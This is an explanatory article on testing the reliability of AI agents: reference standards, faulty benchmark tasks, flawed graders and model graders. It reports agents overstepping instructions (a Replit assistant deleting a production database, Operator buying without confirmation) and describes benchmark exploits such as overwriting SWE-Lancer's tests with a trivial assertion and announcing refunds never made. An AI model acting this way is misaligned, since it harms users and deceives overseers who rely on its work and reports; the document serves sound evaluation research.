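# Checking the reliability of AI agents' decisions against reference standards

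## What it means to check an agent's decision against a reference

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are software functions that read or change something outside the model. Companies use agents to serve customers, edit code and update records. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead its reader, but an agent can also cancel a booking or delete a file, often before anyone has reviewed the decision. Developers check whether an agent decides correctly by comparing its decisions with a reference, such as the known correct outcome of a task or a written policy. They do much of this checking before release and use the results to predict how the agent will behave afterwards.

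An agent judged capable in internal assessments can still fail in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. In one, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In the other, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

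### A customer asks for a refund

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a fictional airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and a written policy that sets out what its AI customer service agent may and may not do. The agent may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers can still cancel, but economy and basic economy passengers can do so only if they bought travel insurance and have a health or weather reason. These rules apply regardless of membership status.

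Suppose an airline's gold member asks for a refund on a basic economy ticket she booked three days ago without insurance, because her plans have changed. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools the airline agent can call, including `get_reservation_details`, `cancel_reservation` and `transfer_to_human_agents`. Looking up the reservation changes nothing, but calling `cancel_reservation` would alter the airline's database and trigger a refund. That call is an action, a step by which the agent would change the world rather than only write text. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps on one attempt at the task, including its messages, its tool calls and the data those calls returned.

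The right decision is to decline. The agent should look up the booking, explain why the ticket does not qualify, and leave the reservation unchanged. Yao and colleagues built some restrictions into the tools, so that a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error message. But they left the agent to enforce the cancellation rules, as the policy text warns it, so the cancellation will go through if the agent gives in.

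An agent's words alone can also cost an airline money. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's public chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot's mistake was entirely in its text, so a check of its actions alone would have missed it.

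### What counts as the reference

Medicine has useful terms for this kind of comparison. Researchers assess a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with a reference standard, which Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, define as "the best available method" for establishing whether a patient has the condition. They reserve the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors. The distinction matters because the best available method may be wrong about some patients, and a new test that gets those patients right will count as mistaken. Estimates of a test's accuracy can also differ because researchers defined the reference standard differently, according to the *STARD 2015* statement, the checklist that those guidelines explain.

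For an agent, the reference standard is whatever testers treat as correct when judging a decision: a known outcome, a written policy, a rule, or an expert's verdict. None of these is necessarily a gold standard. The airline's policy, for instance, lets any passenger change cabin by paying the difference, and lets business passengers cancel at any time. Read literally, it allows the gold member to upgrade to business and then cancel. It is unclear from the text whether the airline would want its agent to suggest this. Experts may also disagree about such cases, so the AI company Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), recommends tasks on which two specialists would independently reach the same verdict.

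Metrology, the science of measurement, also requires a record of where the reference comes from. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) calls a measurement result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. Calibration here means comparing an instrument with a standard of known value. In AI research, the word usually means agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate. In an example from NIST, the US national measurement institute, a company has its reference instrument calibrated against the NIST standard, uses that instrument to calibrate a working standard, and uses the working standard to calibrate its customers' devices. The customers periodically send their devices back for recalibration.

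A test of the refund decision has its own chain. The score depends on the procedure that marked the attempt, the marking depends on an outcome that somebody recorded as correct, and that outcome depends on somebody's reading of the policy. An error at any link carries through to the score. NIST's chain ends in the international system of units, whereas the refund chain ends in a document that the airline's staff wrote and can rewrite. JCGM's note that the specification of a reference must include the time at which it served as one is therefore especially relevant here, because a refusal that was correct under the May policy may be wrong under the June one.

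### Before the action and before the release

Developers can use a reference to check an agent's actions while it is working. A pre-action check tests a proposed action before it takes effect and either allows it or sends it back. In the refund case, the check would intercept the call to `cancel_reservation`, read the booking time, cabin, insurance and flight status, and apply the cancellation rule. Nobody has to work out the best outcome for the customer beforehand. However, the check can't catch cases where the agent wrongly does nothing, because there is no proposed action to test.

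The other place for a reference is a test suite, a collection of reference tasks that developers run before release. Each task has a fixed starting state and a known correct outcome, and each complete attempt at it is called a trial. A grader compares what the agent did with the reference and returns a verdict. The grader may be code, a person, or another AI model, called a model grader.

In τ-bench a language model plays the customer. It follows an instruction that the agent cannot see, which sets out who the customer is, what she wants and what she would settle for. Yao and colleagues wrote these instructions so that, under the policy, only one final state of the database is possible. The conversation can wander, and the agent can look up whatever it likes on the way. When the conversation ends, code computes a reward:

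r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and 0 otherwise, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. Their product, r, is 1 only if both are 1. For the gold member, the expected database is the one the trial started with, so a single cancellation makes r 0, even if the agent handles the rest of the conversation well.

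Developers also keep running the suite after release. Anthropic advises running it after each change to the agent and each model upgrade. Tasks that an agent has learned to pass can move into a regression suite, which checks whether the agent can still do them. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) compare this to unit testing in software engineering, where programmers rerun small tests after every change. They say that the absolute score matters less here than how it changes, and that a sudden drop is the main thing to look for.

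### Four test suites

A few suites recur throughout the research on agents.

τ-bench contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks of the kind just described. It also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k trials at the same task.

τ²-bench is its successor, in which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telecom domain where the simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone. The agent has to talk the customer through the repair, and the suite uses 114 telecom tasks from a pool of 2,285 that a program assembled out of smaller problems.

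GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues use its validation set of 165 tasks, which range from simple lookups to work that combines many tools.

SWE-bench Verified gives a coding agent real problem reports from popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A solution passes only if it makes the failing software tests succeed without breaking any that worked before.

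### Reliable agents and reliable measurements

"Reliable" can describe the agent or the measurement. An agent is reliable if it repeatedly acts correctly under stated conditions. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same verdict when repeated on the same trajectory. Code that compares two databases meets this standard with almost no extra effort, but a model grader may not, since its output can vary between runs.

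Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing over a given length of time and in given operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not transfer directly to AI agents. It is unclear what counts as a failure when an agent reaches the right outcome by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and the surrounding software and data keep changing. They therefore measure several aspects of behaviour separately and leave the formal definition for later. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stay closer to the engineering tradition. They hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence.

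The disagreement is mostly about order, and how much it matters depends on the agent. An airline can specify fairly precisely what counts as a wrong refund and which requests its agent should handle, so it can supply most of what Pan and colleagues ask for. The maker of an assistant that browses the web cannot yet do so.

Accuracy, capability and validity are related to both kinds of reliability but distinct from them. Accuracy is the share of decisions or verdicts that are correct. Capability is what the agent can do, whether or not it does it every time. Validity is whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

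If a programmer accidentally reverses the comparison in the refund grader, it will report "success" whenever the final database differs from the expected one. The grader will give the same verdict in a thousand runs on the same trajectory, so the measurement is perfectly reliable even though every verdict is wrong. Repeating it would never reveal the fault. To find it, someone has to read a few trajectories and compare the verdicts with the policy.

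Validity also depends on what people claim a score measures. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes 50 airline cases adapted from τ²-bench and scores them on the final database and the required facts. A model grader also records whether the agent complied with the policy, but this has zero weight in the score. The score may soundly measure whether conversations end in the right state, but it does not measure how often agents comply with the policy.

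An agent that refuses every refund will get six out of ten requests right if the policy forbids six of them, and it will get the same six right on every run. On a suite made up only of forbidden requests, it would score 100%, but that suite wouldn't test whether it can process a legitimate refund. The agent is entirely consistent, while its accuracy depends on the mix of tasks. Under the outcome-consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues propose, an agent that fails a task in every trial gets the same full mark as one that always succeeds, so consistency has to be read alongside accuracy. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, which avoids one-sided suites such as the one with only forbidden requests.

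The opposite case is an agent that is capable but unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. The agent has shown that it can give the right answer, whichever that is, but a customer who writes in once can't predict which answer she will get.

### From a good score to reliable use

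An airline runs its agent through a test suite to estimate how the agent will handle real customers. Concluding from a passed check that the agent will act reliably in use requires five premises. If one of them is false, the agent may still be reliable, but the score is no longer a good reason to believe it. Concluding from a bad score that the agent is unreliable also requires premises, because an agent that decides correctly will fail a test whose answer key is wrong.

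1. The reference is right. Declining really is the correct decision for the gold member, and the outcome on file says so.

2. The grader applies the reference correctly. It passes the trials in which the agent did what the reference requires, and it passes no others.

3. The testers measured the right quantity, and enough of it. One successful trial shows that the agent can decline. The airline needs to know how often it does, across how many kinds of request, and how much damage the exceptions cause.

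4. The test resembles the use, and the agent behaves alike in both. Real customers plead, change their story and misremember what they bought, and the simulated ones have to do so in roughly the same way. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about medical tests, whose accuracy typically varies between settings and groups of patients. The agent, for its part, must treat a test conversation as it would treat a real one.

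5. Nothing relevant has changed since. The model, its instructions, its tools, the policy and the customers are still those for which the result was obtained, or near enough. Pan and colleagues treat evidence of reliability as valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same, and they want developers to document any change to a prompt, policy, model or tool and retest whatever it affects.

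## Reference tasks and whether their answers are right

An airline that trusts its agent's score assumes that somebody recorded the right outcome for every task and that the grading code can recognise that outcome. In 2025 and 2026, researchers rechecked some of the best-known test suites and found many tasks where at least one of these assumptions was false. In two suites, more than a third of the tasks were faulty.

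### The parts of a task

A reference task has five parts: an instruction, a starting state, a set of tools, a reference solution and a grader. One example is a τ-bench airline task about a customer whose flight ran late. The instruction, the starting database and the grader's comparison of final databases work as they do for the gold member's refund. The tools include `get_user_details`, which looks up the customer, and `send_certificate`, which issues a travel voucher. The reference solution is a list of tool calls that look up the customer and then send a $150 certificate. Those calls produce the database that the grader compares with the agent's.

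Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SABER* that the reference solution breaks the airline's policy. The airline may issue a certificate for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation, and this customer wants neither, so the correct solution stops after the lookup. An agent that follows the policy will therefore fail on every trial, while one that issues the certificate will pass. In a retail task from the same suite, the recorded answer is to exchange an item for the identical item, although the shop's policy requires a different option.

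*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of such tasks into four classes, with 14 subclasses, by whether they lie in the reference solution, the grading script, the instruction or the software environment. In many of its examples, two of these parts conflict. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a suite of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, the instruction names the file `ecg_1000hz.csv` while the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. In another, the instruction asks for drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searches for drug names such as Foscarnet. Each part looks reasonable by itself, and both tasks had passed several rounds of expert review.

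### Where grading code goes wrong

The simplest graders compare text. A grader that requires an exact match rejects a right answer that is worded differently or includes a few extra words. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from WebArena, a suite of tasks on websites. The agent correctly identified which five of the top ten posts about books recommended a single book, but the grader recorded a failure.

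Searching the answer for the expected words allows more variation in phrasing but also lets more wrong answers pass. If the expected word is "refundable", then "not refundable" passes, and so does an answer that lists every possibility. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks use text straight from the database as the expected answer, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them.

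Comparing final states avoids the problem of wording, but it wrongly rejects good work when a task has several acceptable end states and the testers recorded only one. Dong and colleagues re-examined 57 failures on OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software by checking the machine's final state, and found that eight were valid solutions the checks didn't cover. A state comparison wrongly accepts bad work when the expected state is too easy to reach, or when the comparison leaves out something the agent damaged along the way. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise testers to compare the files an agent should have left alone as well as those it should have changed.

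Coding suites mostly rely on unit tests, short programs that call one piece of the code and check the result. A wrong patch passes if no test covers what it breaks. It can also pass if the software that reads the test results misses some of them. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that SWE-bench's software missed many results. A corrected version exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes in SWE-bench Verified.

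Unit tests also reject correct patches, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. For a task in the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The name isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name crashes on import. OpenAI calls these tests too narrow, and the tests for a task in the mathematics library SymPy too wide. SymPy's developers fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests check all three fixes although the task description covers only one bug.

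Fuzz testing runs code on automatically generated inputs and compares its output with that of a trusted implementation. A poor choice of inputs can hide an error. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, turns every negative number into zero, so a program that always returns zero will pass any test that uses only negative numbers. KernelBench, which asks agents to write code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its inputs but kept their shapes and memory layouts the same, so it accepted programs that would have failed on other shapes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by about 31 percentage points. A fuzz test can also reject correct code if it allows too little room for rounding.

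### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a trustworthy task must meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the testers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader returns "success" if and only if the agent did the task. Together they form a chain:

has the ability ⇔ does the task ⇔ the grader returns "success"

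Either link can fail without the other. In the gold member's refund request, task validity fails. The correct final database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that sends only empty replies passes. The grader's check is accurate, since the reservation is unchanged, but the agent passes without being able to read a ticket rule or look up a booking. Requests that the agent should refuse make up 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

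The grader could also be at fault here. If serving a customer includes explaining the refusal, the silent agent has not done the task, and a verdict of "success" is false. Zhu and colleagues use the case as an example of poor task validity but also list it as a breach of their checks on outcomes. The classification depends on what the task is, so testers need to write that down before deciding what the grader will compare. For the gold member, they might require the agent to look up the booking and give the reason for declining.

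A capable agent passes these tasks by refusing for the right reason, so its score is not 38 points too high. But an agent that says nothing scores 38%, so that is the effective baseline, and a score of 35% is below it.

CVE-Bench's task is sound, but its outcome validity fails. It asks agents to attack web applications that have known security holes. In one kind of attack, which takes skill, the attacker slips a conditional SLEEP command into a database query and infers the database's contents from how long the reply takes. The grader only searched the database log for a SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by writing one anywhere in the query, whether or not it ran. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated performance by 32.5%.

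A task can also be invalid because even a capable agent has no way to succeed. In AssistantBench, a suite of questions about the open web, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine. Another search engine then showed it a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. The grader correctly recorded that the agent had not found the answer, but this result doesn't show whether the agent could have found it with a working search engine.

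### How many tasks are faulty

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions, plus a third set of items on honest reporting, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew the items from 17 benchmarks (published test suites for comparing AI systems) that leading AI companies use or that had won conference awards, from faults others had reported, and from their own experience building benchmarks. They then scored ten open-source benchmarks item by item and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. Seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and the developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design.

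The most extreme fault was in SWE-Lancer, a suite of freelance programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the contents without the password. It could therefore replace the tests with a line asserting that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without completing a single job. In WebArena, the grader ignored irrelevant additions to an answer, and a model grader accepted empty replies on tasks with no answer. These faults inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. In OSWorld, by contrast, website changes since its release had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which made the best open-source agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low.

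The 100% on SWE-Lancer and the 38% on τ-bench are scores an agent could get without any of the relevant ability. The errors in KernelBench and OSWorld, however, were in results that real agents had received, so they are better evidence of how far published scores were off.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, reducing the benchmark's overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the result.

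Those findings date from mid-2025, and SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. OpenAI created it in 2024 to fix problems with SWE-bench, having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In February 2026 OpenAI described a new audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138: 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and 5.1% had other problems.

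OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole suite. But even if the other 362 problems were flawless, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks could account for most of the remaining failures. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the suite independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% faulty tasks and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and it has stopped reporting scores on the suite.

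OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited that suite too and found roughly 30% of the tasks broken, the news site The Decoder reports. In July 2026 OpenAI retracted its recommendation and called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers specifically for testing models. Both suites took their tasks from real software projects, whose developers wrote the tests to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for a different one.

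BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries, was also among the ten. Zhu and colleagues cited it as an example of good reporting. Its developers had two people annotate the tasks independently and had experts review the results. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found widespread errors in a smaller version of BIRD. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that about 37% of the tasks in BIRD's November 2025 update are faulty (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%).

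*SALUS* is an automated auditing system, so its own mistakes have to come out of the estimate. On 200 tasks that people had labelled by hand, it flagged 86% of the faulty ones and 9% of the sound ones. If e is the true share of faulty tasks and d is the share that the system flags, then

d = 0.86e + 0.09(1 − e), and so e = (d − 0.09) / 0.77

Medical researchers use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The correction assumes that the system makes mistakes at the same rates on the whole suite as on the 200 labelled tasks.

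None of this measures how often an individual verdict is wrong. Dong and colleagues addressed that by re-examining 150 recorded failures from five suites that test agents on websites and desktop software. They used public trajectories that included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two AI models from different companies labelled every trajectory independently. Two groups of people then labelled all 74 trajectories on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' answers. Majority vote settled the remaining disagreements.

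| Suite | Failures examined | Agent really failed | Grader wrong | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the verdicts, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was impossible as it stood. WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business database, had no detectable errors. The samples are too small to rank the suites, but the kinds of error fit what each grader checks. WebArena's errors came from matching text, and AssistantBench's came from search engines that no longer worked.

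Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and these rates hold for its 40 failures. Then about four of the failures were really successes and about two were impossible tasks, so the agent completed about 64 of 98 feasible tasks, or 65%. This correction assumes that all 60 passes were genuine, which Dong and colleagues did not test because they sampled only failures. The error rate is also uncertain. On the 104 trajectories that everyone labelled, one AI model judged that 7.7% of the verdicts were wrong, while one human group put the figure at 20.2%.

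### What a wrong answer key does to a score

The effect of faulty tasks on measured reliability is clearest in τ-bench, because researchers have scored agents with and without those tasks. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and others included flight cancellations that the policy forbids. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks required actions on dates that had already passed.

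Rabanser and colleagues dropped all 24 faulty tasks and scored agents on the remaining 26. Accuracy rose. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the full 50 tasks, the top-ranked agent has an accuracy of 58.4%, and the thirteen agents listed average 44%. On the page for the 26 clean tasks, the top-ranked agent has 83.1% and the average is 62%. The two pages may list different agents, so the averages are only a rough guide. The gap between the most and least accurate agents also widens, from about 38 points to 51. This fits Cuadron and colleagues' complaint that the faulty tasks had obscured differences between models.

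Calibration, or how well an agent's confidence matches its success, also improved. The top-ranked agent scored 0.71 on the full set and 0.93 on the clean one, where 1 is perfect. Rabanser and colleagues had expected this, since an agent that solves a task and says it is confident will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

For example, suppose an agent gets 45 of 50 tasks right and reports 90% confidence on each, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the answer keys are wrong for 20 tasks, including 18 that the agent solved correctly, the grader will credit it with 27 successes, or 54%. The agent's confidence will appear to be 36 points too high. An airline that relied on this result might send human staff many requests that the agent could have handled.

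The average outcome-consistency score is 0.52 on both pages, because an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent. A team that looked only at consistency would not notice that half of its answer keys were faulty.

If the 24 dropped tasks were harder than the rest, removing them also made the suite easier, which may explain part of the rise in accuracy. Repairing tasks instead of dropping them avoids this problem. Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-bench Verified, that keeps the suite's original coverage. Repair takes more work, though, and each new answer needs to be checked as carefully as the old one.

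### Checking a task before trusting it

Testers can find many of these faults before any score depends on them. They can start by running the reference solution through the grader, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. If the solution fails, something in the task is broken. This check would have exposed an OSWorld task that asks for the battery level on a virtual machine with no battery information, but not the $150 certificate, because the reference solution's wrong tool calls also produced the expected database. Passing shows only that the solution and the grader agree, so someone also has to check the solution against the instruction and the policy.

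People are not especially good at this reading. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a task become attached to their own solution and stop noticing the choices it contains. Their tool, BenchGuard, gives an AI model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment together and prompts it to look for contradictions. On ScienceAgentBench, it found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators then confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable.

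A stricter test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, in which experts had independently corrected 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of these exactly (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13. All five also identified an issue the experts had missed, which was that one reference solution silently discarded two samples that the instruction never mentioned.

The audit cost under $15 and took less than 12 minutes. The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. Someone has to sort these, which took Tu and colleagues less than an hour. They have not yet tested BenchGuard on interactive tasks like τ-bench's, where the agent gets much of its instruction through a conversation. Even so, an audit by several models is now cheap enough that a team has little reason to skip it.

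The next step is to run an agent that does nothing. It will fail the certificate task, as it should under the recorded answer, and pass the gold member's task. The testers can then require evidence that the agent looked up the booking, or at least publish the do-nothing score beside the scores of the agents being tested. Other trivial agents are worth running, such as one that prints everything it can read or one that tries to overwrite the tests.

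Once a few real agents have attempted the suite, the tasks that all of them fail are worth checking next. Such a task may just be hard, but a fault is a likely explanation if the agents are otherwise strong or the task looks easy. Agents that follow the policy would all fail the certificate task, for example. OpenAI applied the same idea on a larger scale when it selected problems that o3 kept failing, and more than half of them turned out to be faulty.

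Tasks that every agent passes are suspect too. In CVE-Bench, agents consistently succeeded in making a web application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could reach the server directly because it was on the same internal network. After they closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

Finally, someone has to read trajectories. El Filali and Bedar say this manual error analysis is usually the most important activity in evaluation. In the certificate task, a reader would see the agent look up the customer, cite the rule about delayed flights and decline, and would have to ask why that counted as a failure. This requires a complete record. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their AI models found eight wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten.

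The sample should include successful trials. Teams tend to investigate failures because they want to fix them, and the score rises each time they correct a trial that was wrongly graded as a failure. If they never read the passes, the wrongly graded ones stay in, and the score overstates the agent's performance a little more with each round of repairs.

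## When another AI model does the grading

Code can compare two databases, but it is poorly suited to checking whether an agent explained a refusal properly or planned a sensible trip. Long computer tasks are especially hard to check with code because an agent may take hundreds of steps, and a check of the final state ignores how it got there, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out. People can read the whole trajectory, but this is slow and costly, so testers often ask another AI model to grade it. Model graders make mistakes too. Dong and colleagues, whose audit found errors in code-based graders, warn that each added model grader must also be validated.

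### How a model grader works

A model grader receives the task, a record of the trial and a standard to judge by. If the standard is a reference answer, the grader decides whether the agent's answer means the same thing. For work with no single right answer, the standard is usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria that are each worth points. The grader gives either one verdict on the whole trial or a separate verdict on each criterion.

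In WebVoyager, a suite of tasks on live websites, the grader is a model that looks at the screenshots and the agent's final answer, then returns "success" or "failure". *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate grader from Microsoft Research, the Universal Verifier. It first writes a rubric from the task alone. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and scores the criteria. A separate pass checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

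The Universal Verifier reports a process score and an outcome. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

Writing a good rubric is difficult. Rosset and colleagues found that models added requirements that weren't in the task, and that an agent could lose points on several overlapping criteria for one early mistake. They also found that when a model wrote and scored the rubric in a single step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. They estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in their grader.

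### Two kinds of error

A grader can fail good work or pass bad work. Its sensitivity is the share of good work that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) compares a model grader with human reviewers on 100 computer tasks:

| | Grader: success | Grader: failure | Total |
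|---|---|---|---|
| People: success | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| People: failure | 0 | 71 | 71 |

The sensitivity is 23/29, or 79%, and the specificity is 71/71, or 100%. The overall agreement of 94% doesn't show this difference. It also looks better than it should because most trials failed, so a grader that marked every trial as failed without reading it would have agreed with the reviewers 71% of the time.

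Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would arise by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two graders who hand out verdicts at random in the same proportions, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is 0.29 × 0.23 + 0.71 × 0.77 = 0.613, so κ is (0.94 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a model grader and a formal rule both judged whether the tool results supported the agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 trajectories, but kappa was only 0.09, because both rejected most answers and so would agree about 75% of the time by chance.

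Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of evaluation, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

### Measured accuracy in 2026

Several groups have recently compared model graders with human graders on tasks done by agents that use websites, desktop software or phones. Rosset and colleagues tested three graders on the same 140 trajectories. *OpenComputer* (2026), *CUA-Universe* (2026) and *iPrefBench* (2026) each report on a grader for their own tasks.

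| Grader | Published | Trials | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, using GPT-4o (Rosset and colleagues) | April | 140 | 67% | 76% | 55% | 0.31 |
| WebJudge, using o4-mini (Rosset and colleagues) | April | 140 | 72% | 67% | 78% | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier, using GPT-5.2 (Rosset and colleagues) | April | 140 | 81% | 68% | 99% | 0.64 |
| *OpenComputer* | May | 120 | 79% | – | – | – |
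| *Interactive Reward Agent* | July | 100 | 94% | 79% | 100% | 0.84 |
| *CUA-Universe* | September | 960 | 97% | about 95% | about 99% | 0.94 |
| *iPrefBench* | October | 100 | 97% | – | – | 0.94 |

The sensitivity and specificity for *CUA-Universe* are calculated from its other published figures. The results from April to October are not evidence of steady progress, because the tasks and the human instructions differ. Accuracy on one set of trajectories may not carry over to another. WebVoyager's developers reported 85.3% agreement with people for an earlier version of their grader, but Rosset and colleagues measured 48% agreement on a second set of 106 trajectories.

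A newer model doesn't necessarily fix a weak grader. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's grader on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, it mostly became stricter. Its specificity on the 140 trajectories rose from 55% to 90%, but its sensitivity fell from 76% to 56%.

Code may still be the better choice where it can inspect the result directly. On *OpenComputer*'s 120 tasks, hard-coded checks agreed with the human verdict 113 times, while the model grader agreed with it 95 times. The model had to infer from a few screenshots what the code could read from the application, such as terminal output that had scrolled out of view.

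Human verdicts are an imperfect reference too. On the 106 trajectories, the Universal Verifier's kappa with the human verdict was 0.58, while the kappa between human annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is true but a modest standard. They also rechecked 30 trajectories that experts had marked as successes for an earlier test of graders, and judged eight to be failures.

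### When graders share a mistake

Suppose two model graders see what the agent tells the customer but not its tool calls. In 100 refund requests, the agent succeeds 60 times and fails 40 times, and in 20 of the failures it announces a refund that it never made. Both graders pass the 60 successes and the 20 false announcements, and fail the other 20 trials. They agree on every trial, so their kappa is 1, but each catches only 20 of the 40 failures, a specificity of 50%.

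Using models from different companies reduces this problem less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models is worth about

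k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which makes nine models worth 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single model 71.8%.

Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so a panel may do better on clear-cut agent tasks. But Caban cites a similar result for agents that use tools. A panel of three models had a kappa of 0.432 with human annotators, lower than the 0.567 for a single GPT-4o-mini grader. The kappa between two people was 0.835.

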